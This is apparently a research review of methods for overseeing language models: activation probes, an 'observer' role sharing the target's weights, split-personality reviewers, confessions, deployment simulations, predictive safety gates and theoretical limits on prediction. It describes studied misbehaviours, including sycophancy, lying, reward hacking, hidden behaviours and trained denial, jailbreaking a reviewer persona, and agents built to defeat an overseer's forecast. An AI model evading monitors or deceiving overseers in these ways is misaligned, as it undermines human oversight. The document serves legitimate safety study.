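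This is the best reason to read a target's internals, but it does not require an overseer made from a copy of the target. The probe has its own weights, trained from scratch on true and false statements written mostly without the target's involvement. It is not fully separate, because its input comes from the target's activations, but it has no goals that it could have inherited from the target.

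For ordinary behaviour, the case for giving up independence is much weaker. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that an overseer with separate weights can rely on the transcript with no measurable loss in performance. However, the overseer, Opus 4.8, was far more capable than the models it judged. Developers of the most advanced models will have no stronger model to use as an overseer, and none of these experiments tested a text reader weaker than its target.

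An overseer that already has the target's weights loses no further independence by reading the original run, so it might as well take the extra 0.01. An outside auditor with a copy of the weights and an exact record of the tokens could also rebuild the computation later on its own machines. The overseer would still share the target's weights, but its operators would not have to depend on the developer's live system.

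Oldfield and colleagues tested simple behaviours, with two possible answers and no written reasoning. The available evidence doesn't show a larger gain on average in long tasks, though one is possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored agents that pursued hidden side tasks over many steps. Their best probes scored 0.987, while the best text monitor that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977. The probes also used far less compute.

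A difference of 0.01 in AUROC may matter a lot or not at all once someone has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey injected instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe.

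## An observer that shares the assistant's weights

Each of Oldfield and colleagues' monitors answered one fixed question about its target. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes an overseer that also runs on the target's weights but answers any question about the target in ordinary language. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role alongside user and assistant, the *observer*, which oversees the assistant. They call this approach *introspective oversight*.

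Giving the observer a separate role lets developers reward it for accuracy alone. They could instead ask the assistant what it did, but standard training rewards an assistant more for accurate statements about the world than for accurate statements about itself, and an assistant that has just lied may repeat the lie.

### How the observer learns

Developers can pause a conversation at any point and question the observer. They can ask what the assistant is about to do after the user's message (a *prospective* question), or what it has done after its reply (a *retrospective* question). Neither the question nor the answer enters the assistant's context, so asking doesn't affect what the assistant does next.

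Training starts with about 50,000 worked examples, half of each kind. For the prospective half, the researchers sampled five replies from the assistant to each prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, then wrote questions whose answers should fit at least four of the five. In one example, the user asks a math problem about two people rowing boats, and the observer has to predict the opening words of the assistant's reply.

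For the retrospective half, a hidden instruction gave the assistant one of 500 traits, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. Haiku received the instruction and the reply, and wrote a question and answer about the reply. The observer received the reply without the instruction.

Reinforcement learning then teaches the observer to reason before it answers. Some questions describe an edit to a prompt and ask how often the assistant would behave in a certain way afterwards. The researchers find the right answer by sampling ten replies to the edited prompt. If k of them show the behaviour and the observer predicts a probability p, its reward is

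1 − (p − y)², where y = (k + ½)/11

The adjustment keeps y slightly away from 0 and 1, because ten samples aren't enough to establish that something never happens. If the assistant shows the behaviour in 2 of the 10 replies, y is about 0.23. An observer that predicts 20% scores 0.999, and one that predicts 90% scores 0.55. Other questions are multiple choice, with wrong options based on four other models' replies to the same prompt, so the observer has to know this assistant's habits and can't just pick the most plausible reply.

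Both roles use the same adapted weights, so training the observer also changes the assistant. To limit this change, the researchers interleave the observer's training with *on-policy distillation*. The model in training writes replies as the assistant, and the distillation pulls its probabilities for each token towards those of the original Qwen3.6-27B. The observer's training answers all describe the original assistant, so without this step the observer might learn descriptions that no longer fit the assistant.

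Sampled behaviour determines the right answer in only part of this training. In the hidden-trait examples, which supply 79% of the text the observer learns to write in the supervised stage, the right answer is whatever Haiku wrote. In one example, a user asked the museum educator to reply in English and in lower case. The educator did both while complaining about the request, but Haiku wrote that it "did not fully comply". About 15% of the hidden-trait answers quote a reply other than the one they accompany. An observer trained on such answers is partly learning to predict Haiku, much as Christiano and colleagues' human simulator learns to predict the people who label its training data.

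### Results on five kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers tested the observer on tasks outside its training:

- Sycophancy: the assistant changes its verdict on whether someone behaved badly to match the user's opinion.
- Lies under pressure: the assistant gives a different answer to a chemistry or biology question once the user mentions, for example, building a weapon.
- Reward hacking: a coding agent is about to cheat on tests that no honest solution can pass.
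- False claims: the assistant claims to be human, or to have run code that it never ran.
- Value leakage: the assistant's estimate of some quantity, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes, shifts when a donation to a good or bad cause depends on it.

The labels for sycophancy, pressure and value leakage come from repeated sampling with and without the pressure, so they don't depend on one model's opinion of a reply. The average AUROCs over the five tasks, without reasoning, were:

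| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training in the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | 0.864 |
| External transcript monitor (GLM-5.3) | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original Qwen3.6-27B reading the transcript as text | 0.793 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

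Honesty training fine-tunes the assistant on general examples of honest answers. It normally includes a special prompt, but the researchers left it out because the observer had no tuned prompt either. With that prompt, honesty training's score rises to 0.884, and the observer's remaining lead comes from the value leakage task, where it scores 0.123 higher. Both average about 0.91 across the other four tasks. Value leakage tests predictions of how the assistant's estimates would shift under a different prompt, which is closer to the observer's training in prediction than to admitting a lie.

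The separate role may not account for all of the difference between 0.877 and 0.907, because the run that trained in the assistant's own role also had no multiple-choice questions and no distillation during reinforcement learning.

When each method reasoned first and then stated a percentage, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3, a much larger model, scored 0.822. Reinforcement learning had raised the observer's score from 0.719, while its reasoning grew from about 600 tokens to 1,700. The researchers suspect that scores are lower with reasoning mainly because of the answer format. Without reasoning, they read the exact probability the network gives each answer. A stated percentage is coarser, so cases with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.23 may both come out as "20%", and their order is lost.

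But GLM-5.3 also switched formats and lost only 0.006, while the observer lost 0.084. GLM-5.3 may have gained more from reasoning, which would hide part of its loss. Whatever the cause, the observer's advantage over a good outside reader appears only when developers read its probabilities directly. The researchers did not test the accuracy of its free-form answers, although answering open questions is one of the method's main attractions.

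### Whether the weights explain the advantage

Inkling-Small and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both larger than Qwen3.6-27B, learned from the same data as the observer but did not share the assistant's weights. The researchers take their low scores as evidence of privileged access.

Access alone can't explain a gap this wide. GLM-5.3 had neither the weights nor any training on this assistant, and it scored 0.828 from the transcripts. The two trained models must therefore either have started much weaker than GLM-5.3 or have got worse in training. The paper's appendix on them gives only scores after training, at three learning rates for each model, so it doesn't show which happened. The best average it gives for Inkling-Small is 0.663, slightly below the figure in the main text.

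The scores on individual tasks suggest that something went wrong with the comparison. On false claims, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, while the two trained models scored between 0.52 and 0.63, not far above guessing. Catching these lies doesn't require access to the weights. In one, the assistant tells a fellow gamer that it is a "flesh-and-blood player" living in Singapore's time zone. But on lies under pressure, Inkling-Small scored as high as 0.851, above the observer's 0.814.

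Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access in their more balanced comparison of two similar-sized models. They also developed the method behind the observer's questions about edited prompts. But the wider evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour are more informative than explanations from other models.

The introspective-oversight experiments contain one clearer sign of an advantage. In a separate test, each method saw only a user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the reply that would follow. The untrained assistant, a Qwen model, got 58% right, but only 50% when it read the prompt as text to be judged. GLM-5.3 got 48%. The assistant's advantage therefore seems to come more from being in the position to write the reply than from general familiarity with its own habits. The observer got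 63%, and an activation oracle did best with 71%.

The observer's main results also provide little evidence about the effect of access to the original computation. Those transcripts came from the assistant before training, and the observer processed them with weights that its training had altered. This may have made little difference, since Oldfield and colleagues found only a small gain from the original computation. A closer control would be a copy of Qwen3.6-27B trained on the same data but given every conversation as text in a single message. If it matched the observer, the advantage would come from having similar weights and the right training, and developers would not need to question the model in the middle of its own conversation.

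### How training the observer changed the assistant

After training the observer, the researchers collected new transcripts from the altered assistant and retested the methods. They did the same after the run that trained the assistant's own role.

| Method | Original assistant | After observer training | After training in the assistant's own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 | – |
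| Asking the assistant | 0.776 | 0.892 | 0.872 |
| External transcript monitor | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.873 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 | 0.849 | 0.828 |

Developers who have trained an observer can therefore do almost as well by asking the assistant.

The researchers offer three possible explanations. The assistant's behaviour may have changed in ways that make it easier to detect in a transcript. The skill of accurate reporting may have spread from the observer's role to the assistant's. Or training may have made the network's internal representations easier to decode.

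GLM-5.3, which receives only text, gained least from observer training, so easier transcripts are probably not the main cause of the gains. There is some evidence that the representations changed. On sycophancy, the activation oracle's score rose from 0.638 to 0.829 after observer training. Honesty training improved the transcript monitors but did not change the oracle's score.

The new test cases may also be easier. The researchers keep a case only if the assistant behaves consistently when they sample it several times. Of 1,721 cases in which the original assistant was sycophantic, the altered assistant was consistently sycophantic in 43.8% and consistently not in 7.8%. The researchers excluded the rest, about half, as ambiguous or unstable. If the cases they kept are the more blatant ones, any monitor would find them easier.

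Distillation preserved the assistant's abilities better than its habits. Scores on most standard tests rose or fell by only a few percentage points, but replies became shorter, and some contained only a bare answer. The researchers sampled new replies to 120 of the training prompts and found that 70% of the answers about predicted behaviour still applied, as did 34% of the answers about hidden traits. The 34% figure probably overstates the change because each of those answers describes one reply, and a new reply from the original assistant would often not match it either.

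The changes in the assistant's behavior look harmless or mildly good. On one set of impossible coding tests, the rate of confirmed cheating fell from 3.3% to 0.9%, and the assistant still rarely lied under pressure. But developers can't train this observer without altering the system it oversees. The researchers think the assistant's training could plausibly affect the observer too, so if that training made the assistant misaligned, the observer might also be compromised.

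They therefore advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because it could learn to evade the observer. Suppose developers penalise the assistant whenever the observer reports a lie. Because both roles use the same weights, training can reduce the penalty either by making the assistant lie less or by making the observer miss more lies. An assistant can also learn to fool an outside monitor, but training the assistant doesn't change that monitor's weights.

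### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

The observer's training answers describe the original assistant, yet it scored almost as well on the altered one. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied a similar effect in a simpler setting. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The recorded explanations all came from the model before training. Training minimises

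L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

The first term is small when the model gives the recorded explanation e in reply to question q. The second term penalises the model when its answers y to ordinary prompts x differ from the original model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The original model's probabilities are p₀, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty serves the same purpose as distillation does for the observer.

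Even so, some drift remains. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the recorded explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way. It would still predict a change if it had only learned the recorded explanations, but not if it tracked its own behaviour. On test questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation favoured its new behaviour 79% of the time, compared with 82% on a second sycophancy task and 63% on a task about refusals. Guo and colleagues call this effect *introspective coupling*.

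To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on explanations of the altered one. The copy explained the altered model less accurately than the altered model explained itself. They also copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how much each swap changed the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the trained model, 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original. So after training, answers and explanations depend on much the same activations.

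The coupling disappeared without the penalty. In another experiment, it also disappeared when fewer than about 70% of the training explanations matched the model's current behaviour. Yet it persisted when all the explanations came from Llama, even though these agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Accuracy in that case fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of when coupling arises is incomplete.

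If the observer works the same way, its reports can stay accurate through later training without new labels. But a report that depends on the same activations as the behaviour it describes is not an independent check, and a change to those activations could affect both. Guo and colleagues leave open whether explanations would stay faithful in a model that became misaligned and learned to deceive.

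### Keeping the overseer out of the assistant

*Split Personality Training* removes the overseer's influence on the assistant, but not the assistant's influence on the overseer. The overseer, called the "honest persona", is an adapter that stays off while the assistant writes. When the reply is complete, a program switches the adapter on and inserts a prompt for a review, which ends in PASS or FAIL. Developers can therefore train the overseer to be as suspicious as they like without changing the assistant's behaviour.

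The researchers designed the training data to keep the persona from merely learning to imitate an outside reviewer. They sampled the target's replies under both a neutral instruction and one that invited misbehaviour, such as avoiding any criticism that might upset the author of an essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews after seeing both versions. The persona has to produce these reviews without seeing the comparison, which encourages it to draw on the target's knowledge.

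The main test used a Llama-3.3-70B model that, like the Claude model in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, had learned to exploit invented reward-model biases, and had then been trained to deny doing so. With the adapter off, the model never admitted to a biased reply. With it on, the honest persona flagged 96.6% of biased replies and wrongly flagged 4.7% of clean ones. An ordinary Llama flagged 46.1% of the biased replies, but it lacked both knowledge of the biases and training in reviewing, so hidden knowledge may not explain the whole gap. The persona's reviews are better evidence of hidden knowledge, since many named the fictional Oxford study behind the biases even though the persona's training examples contained none of those biases.

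Access to the original computation did not help here. In one variant, the adapter left the activations from the assistant's turn unchanged and affected only what came afterwards. This variant's overall accuracy was 85% to 87%, compared with 96% when the adapter also reprocessed the conversation.

The persona's one conspicuous weakness was in detecting fabricated statistics, which it did very poorly unless its training covered them. The researchers suspect that a model can invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, an overseer on the same weights would share the error, but an outside checker could look the figure up.

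The persona also reads whatever the user wrote, so a user can try to manipulate it. An automated attacker, told to get harmful replies past the review, succeeded after four attempts on average. Adding "I note I am being jailbroken" to the review prompt protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts, but similar changes did not help a Gemma model.

*Confessions*, a method from Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, separates the overseer from the assistant less. The same model writes its main answer and then a confession, and the reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on success at the task. This addresses the conflict that Saunders described, in which an honest explanation lowers the reward for the action. *Split Personality Training* says that the method misses little misbehaviour, but that training for honesty could in theory harm the model's ordinary work because the same weights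 do both. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* objects that confessions cover one narrow kind of report, while an observer can be asked any question.

| | Confessions | Observer | Split personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers | The model, after its main answer | A separate role in the same network | An adapter that is off while the assistant writes |
| What training rewards or teaches | Honest confessions, scored apart from the task | Answers about the assistant, many checked against sampled behaviour | Reviews by an outside model that saw two versions |
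| Can training the overseer change the assistant? | Yes | Yes, though distillation limits the change | No |

Switching the adapter off keeps changes to the overseer from affecting the assistant. Retraining the assistant can still affect the overseer, because the honest persona then runs on the new weights.

### Targets with something to hide

The researchers have not tested the observer on models with hidden objectives. The split-personality result is encouraging because an overseer running on the target's weights exposed what the target had learned to deny. But the target learned this denial in its ordinary role, before the honest persona existed. Training the target to mislead the overseer as well would be a harder test.

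*AuditBench* (2026) supplies suitable models. It contains versions of Llama 3.3 70B and smaller Qwen models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. Training these models not to confess made them admit their behaviours less often.

Success on some hidden behaviours may not carry over to others. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested an existing "introspection adapter", which is trained on many models with known behaviours and learns to make models describe themselves. On fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, its success rate ranged from 100% to zero. Where it failed completely, it named a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time.

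The alternative method trains a new adapter for each target. It subtracts the target's average activations on neutral prompts from its average on the fine-tuning data, then trains the adapter to keep that difference active while the model describes itself. The method detected all seven hidden behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones, but an auditor needs the fine-tuning data to use it.

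Models also confess to traits they were never trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four such traits, including self-promotion and making up citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Qwen3.6-27B, the model the observer is built on, did so on 2.5%. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden trait and an overseer detects it 90% of the time. If the overseer also accuses 20% of clean models, only a third of its accusations are correct, compared with four in five if it accuses 2.5% of them.

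## Models that predict what another model will do

Half of the observer's first training examples were questions about what the assistant was about to do. Some oversight systems rely entirely on such forecasts. Before the target acts, a simulator predicts what it will do or what will happen as a result, and a judge decides whether to allow the action. Developers can use the forecasts to decide whether to release a model or let an agent take its next step.

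### Simulating a release

The most direct simulator of a model is the model itself, running in conditions like those it will meet after release. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this approach to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. The system works as follows:

1. The researchers sample recent conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
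2. The candidate model, which is not yet public, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Graders label each reply. They are separate calls to GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each category of misbehaviour. The share of replies they flag is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

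For example, if the graders flag 30 of 100,000 simulated replies and later flag 45 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use, in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In categories where the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

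For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was more accurate on average than the simulation, although the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own release. The model and conversations now matched the real ones, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences caused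 most of the worst errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even an exact copy of the target can therefore predict its behavior poorly if the simulated environment differs from the real one.

The surroundings are hardest to reproduce for agents, whose actions depend on files and network services. The candidate can't work on live systems because it might do the damage that the simulation is supposed to forecast. In tests on coding work by OpenAI's staff, another model therefore simulated the responses of the candidate's tools. A judge then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. Random guessing would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The judge picked it 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the tool simulator could consult the original conversation, the codebase, past tool responses and read-only network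 services.

A copy might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. A detector classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

This system uses the target's own weights for prediction but leaves judgement to another model. The graders are not fully independent, since they come from the same developer and, for misaligned actions, they read the target's written reasoning. An accurate forecast would not reveal what the graders miss, because the same graders measure the outcome. Suppose 40 in 100,000 replies are deceptive and the graders catch half of them, both before and after release. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 20 in 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect.

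Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

Outside auditors can run a less accurate version without the developer's private records. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they started from recent OpenAI conversations.

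### Forecasting one step at a time

A forecast of rates can't stop a particular action, but *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that can. When an agent that operates a computer proposes an action, a language model acts as a *world model*, meaning that it predicts how the environment will respond. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists which written safety policies those consequences would violate. A fixed rule turns that list into a risk score, and the action goes ahead only if the score is below a threshold. If no proposed action passes, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

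For example, an agent setting up a programming project might change the operating system's own version of Python. This fixes the immediate problem but breaks other programs that rely on the old version. A check that considered only the current step would probably allow the change.

This simulator models the target's surroundings, so it works without the target's weights. Chen and colleagues trained a small simulator on predictions from several stronger models. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, though they assume the agent itself is not malicious.

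Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, asked whether the forecasts themselves cause such results. In their main experiments, the same model acted as both agent and forecaster. They compared agents with no forecasts, agents with optional access to forecasts, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the forecast. On a set of digital office tasks, optional forecasts lowered the safety score of Qwen3.5-27B from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100, while the gate raised it to 85.1. Across four models, agents with the gate used about six times as many tokens as agents without forecasts.

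The researchers then tampered with the forecasts while keeping the gate. The results for Qwen3.5-27B were:

| Basis for the gate's feedback | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Forecasts with irrelevant content | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

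Inverted forecasts gave the best safety score because the agent got almost nothing done and so had few chances to break a rule. A high safety score is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts are accurate. The sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, showed each action's actual effect, but the agent still broke rules later in the task.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts in isolation, using recorded runs. Several models missed many more risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next step, even where their overall accuracy held up. Accuracy can hide these misses because most actions are safe. If 95 of 100 actions are safe, a forecaster that always answers "safe" is 95% accurate but misses all five risky actions.

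With Qwen still as the agent and Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the forecaster, the gate again improved safety but somewhat reduced task completion. This kind of gate therefore does not require the forecaster to share the agent's weights.

### Whether a model is its own best predictor

Predicting the target's behaviour is a harder test for a separate simulator. If every model were its own best predictor, developers would have to give up separate training to get the best forecasts. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became the standard experiment. Two models learn from the same record of the first model's behaviour, and both then predict what the first model will do on new tasks. If the first model predicts better, it seems to be drawing on something not in the record.

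The questions were about properties of short answers. For example, a model might have to give the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" without first writing the continuation. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Each model trained on about 30,000 examples, and the test tasks came from datasets not used in training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

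Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then identifying the property they were asked to predict. This would explain why self-prediction failed on longer outputs. When models had to predict the length of a response or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

An overseer would be more interested in whether a model gives in to pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?", and the advantage also disappeared on that question. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

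Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know what a model would do on their simple tasks can just run it. An overseer with a copy of the weights can do the same. Self-prediction would be more useful where running the model is too slow or dangerous, but those cases usually involve the longer behaviour that the models could not predict.

Similarity may explain the advantage better than identity does. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict other models better the more alike they are, and that being the same model gave no further benefit.

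In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represents. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own activations, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Training the conversion first raised its score to 74.1. Much of the larger model's shortfall therefore came from having to convert the activations, which a simulator that reads only text would not need to do.

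In another of their tasks, which required no activations, the models had to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer to a question, and what the new answer would be. After training on the same examples, Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. This is strong evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting its own behavior on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage with more varied edits to realistic prompts.

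*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of questions about models' own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. Both predicted that a short misleading statement would not change their answer, but when the researchers inserted it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten.

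Training improved models' predictions of model behaviour, but the improvement did not always come from self-knowledge. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on one task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the predictor's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

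With a good record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model can also predict its behaviour better than the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, used a model's measured history to predict how often the model would behave in certain ways. Its predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions from the same history. Estimating the rates by running the model on invented scenarios did worse still on average, at 0.14, though it reached 0.56 for misaligned behaviour by agents. Williams and colleagues had better results from running the model, perhaps because they started from real conversations.

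Other evidence supports using the target as a source of information about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations kept their advantage even over explanations by stronger models from other families. The advantage also held for the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out their reasoning first. The trained observer's large lead over outside models is weaker support because of the problems with that comparison. A developer could have the target explain itself and a separate model make the forecast, but a target trying to conceal something would then control part of the evidence.

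The evidence does not show that a simulator has to be a copy of a model to predict whether the model will give in to pressure or how it will respond to ordinary edits. A copy or close relative is better at predicting short answers and responses to planted hints, and running the copy is better still whenever that is safe.

### An agent that does the opposite

Even a perfect copy can't predict every agent. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to send an email, and the overseer has a program F that reads an agent's code and situation and outputs "send" or "hold". Call the agent D, and suppose it works like this:

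1. Run F on D's own code and the present situation.
2. If F outputs "send", hold the email.
3. If F outputs "hold", send the email.

Whatever F outputs is wrong. Improving F doesn't help, because D can run the improved version too. This is a *diagonal argument*, named after Georg Cantor's method of constructing a sequence that differs from every sequence in a list.

If F works by running a copy of D, it never reaches an answer at all. The copy begins by running F, which starts another copy of D, and so on. In terms of running times, F must take at least as long as D, and D must take longer than F:

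T(F) ≥ T(D) and T(D) > T(F)

No finite times satisfy both conditions.

The argument assumes that D has F's code and inputs, that F is deterministic and that D has time to finish running it. If any of these assumptions fails, D is no longer guaranteed to make F's forecast wrong. If D must act within a million steps and F needs two million, D can't finish computing the forecast, but F can run D for its full million steps and see what it does. If the overseer keeps F secret, D has to guess the forecast. If F chooses its forecast by flipping a coin that D can't see, F will be right half the time, so its forecasts are useless but D can't make all of them wrong.

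The overseer can also stop D without forecasting its choice. It can refuse to run any agent whose code begins by consulting F, or wait until D proposes to send the email and then block the action, as the gate in *SafePred* would.

If the overseer shows an agent a forecast of its behavior, the agent may also make that forecast wrong without meaning to. When agents in Zhao and colleagues' office tasks consulted an optional forecast, they changed their proposed action about 90% of the time. Those forecasts described the consequences of the proposed action, so changing the action did not make them wrong, but it would have made a forecast of the action itself wrong.

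Secrecy is harder when the simulator is a copy of the target, because the target's own weights are a good guide to what the simulator will predict. Binder and colleagues warn that a model that can introspect might coordinate with copies of itself without communicating. They tested models after training them to predict their own behavior and saw no clear improvement in this kind of coordination.

### Two predictors, and programs that never stop

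David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) proves a related limit on two devices that try to predict each other. Each device has a setup, which fixes the question it will answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Suppose the first device is set up to answer whether the second will output yes, and the second is set up to answer whether the first will output no. Suppose also that both are right. If the first outputs yes, then the second outputs yes, which means that the first outputs no. If the first outputs no, then the second outputs no, which means that the first outputs yes. Both cases are contradictory, so the devices can't both be right.

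The proof requires that each device be right every time and that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. It doesn't rule out one device predicting the other perfectly, which is all an overseer needs, or both being right often. In the example, exactly one device is right. If each device could face either question, there would be four combinations, and both devices could be right in two of them, so they could still average 75% accuracy.

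Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), start from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people. For any harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if T stops, so the checker would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T.

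This rules out a checker that is always right about every possible program, including programs with unlimited time and memory, but not a checker that only handles programs with a fixed limit. If a program must stop after a million steps, the checker can run it in isolation for a million steps and look at the result. A language model with a cap on the length of its replies also always stops. A checker may also reject everything it can't show to be safe, though it will then reject some harmless programs.

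For real models, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens at each step has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. That is too many to check, so Williams and colleagues sampled them.

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues more broadly that no monitor, human or AI, can reliably predict certain capabilities of advanced systems before they appear. Some of his reasons, such as slow human reactions, don't apply to AI simulators, but others do, especially the difficulty of foreseeing behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact. He accepts that the development of some specific capabilities may be predictable, so his argument doesn't rule out forecasting known kinds of misbehaviour. The argument is a bigger problem for simulations based on old conversations, because those conversations may never prompt a new model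 to use its new abilities.

### Fitting the model inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a reasoner within the world can't hold an exact model of the whole world, because the model would have to include every detail of the reasoner and so be as big as the reasoner.

An overseer with three bits of memory has 8 possible states and a target with two bits has 4, so together they form a world with 32 states. A faithful model, in the control-theory sense, needs a different overseer state for each state of the thing it models. This overseer can therefore faithfully model the target, but not the whole world. That limit matters for oversight when the target's behaviour depends on the details of the overseer's state, as D's does, because predicting the target then requires modelling the overseer as well. A coarser model of both may still predict well.

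*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by weighing a vast class of possible environments. Roughly, the class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is too complex to belong to this class, so if its environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the possibilities it considers, and the usual guarantees about its learning no longer apply.

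Prediction may still be possible without a guarantee, and the exclusion doesn't apply to language models, which are ordinary programs that another computer can run. An overseer with enough memory can hold a complete copy of a target model, provided the target does not also contain a complete copy of the overseer.

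## Whether a simulator takes on the traits of the agent it simulates

An overseer that runs a complete copy of its target also runs whatever gives the target its aims. A good enough simulator might therefore stop being a separate party. The collapse argument spells out this worry:

1. To predict an agent exactly, a simulator must compute what the agent would compute.
2. The simulator then contains a process equivalent to the agent.
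3. That process shapes the simulator's output.
4. An overseer that relies on the output therefore gives the agent a part in judging itself.

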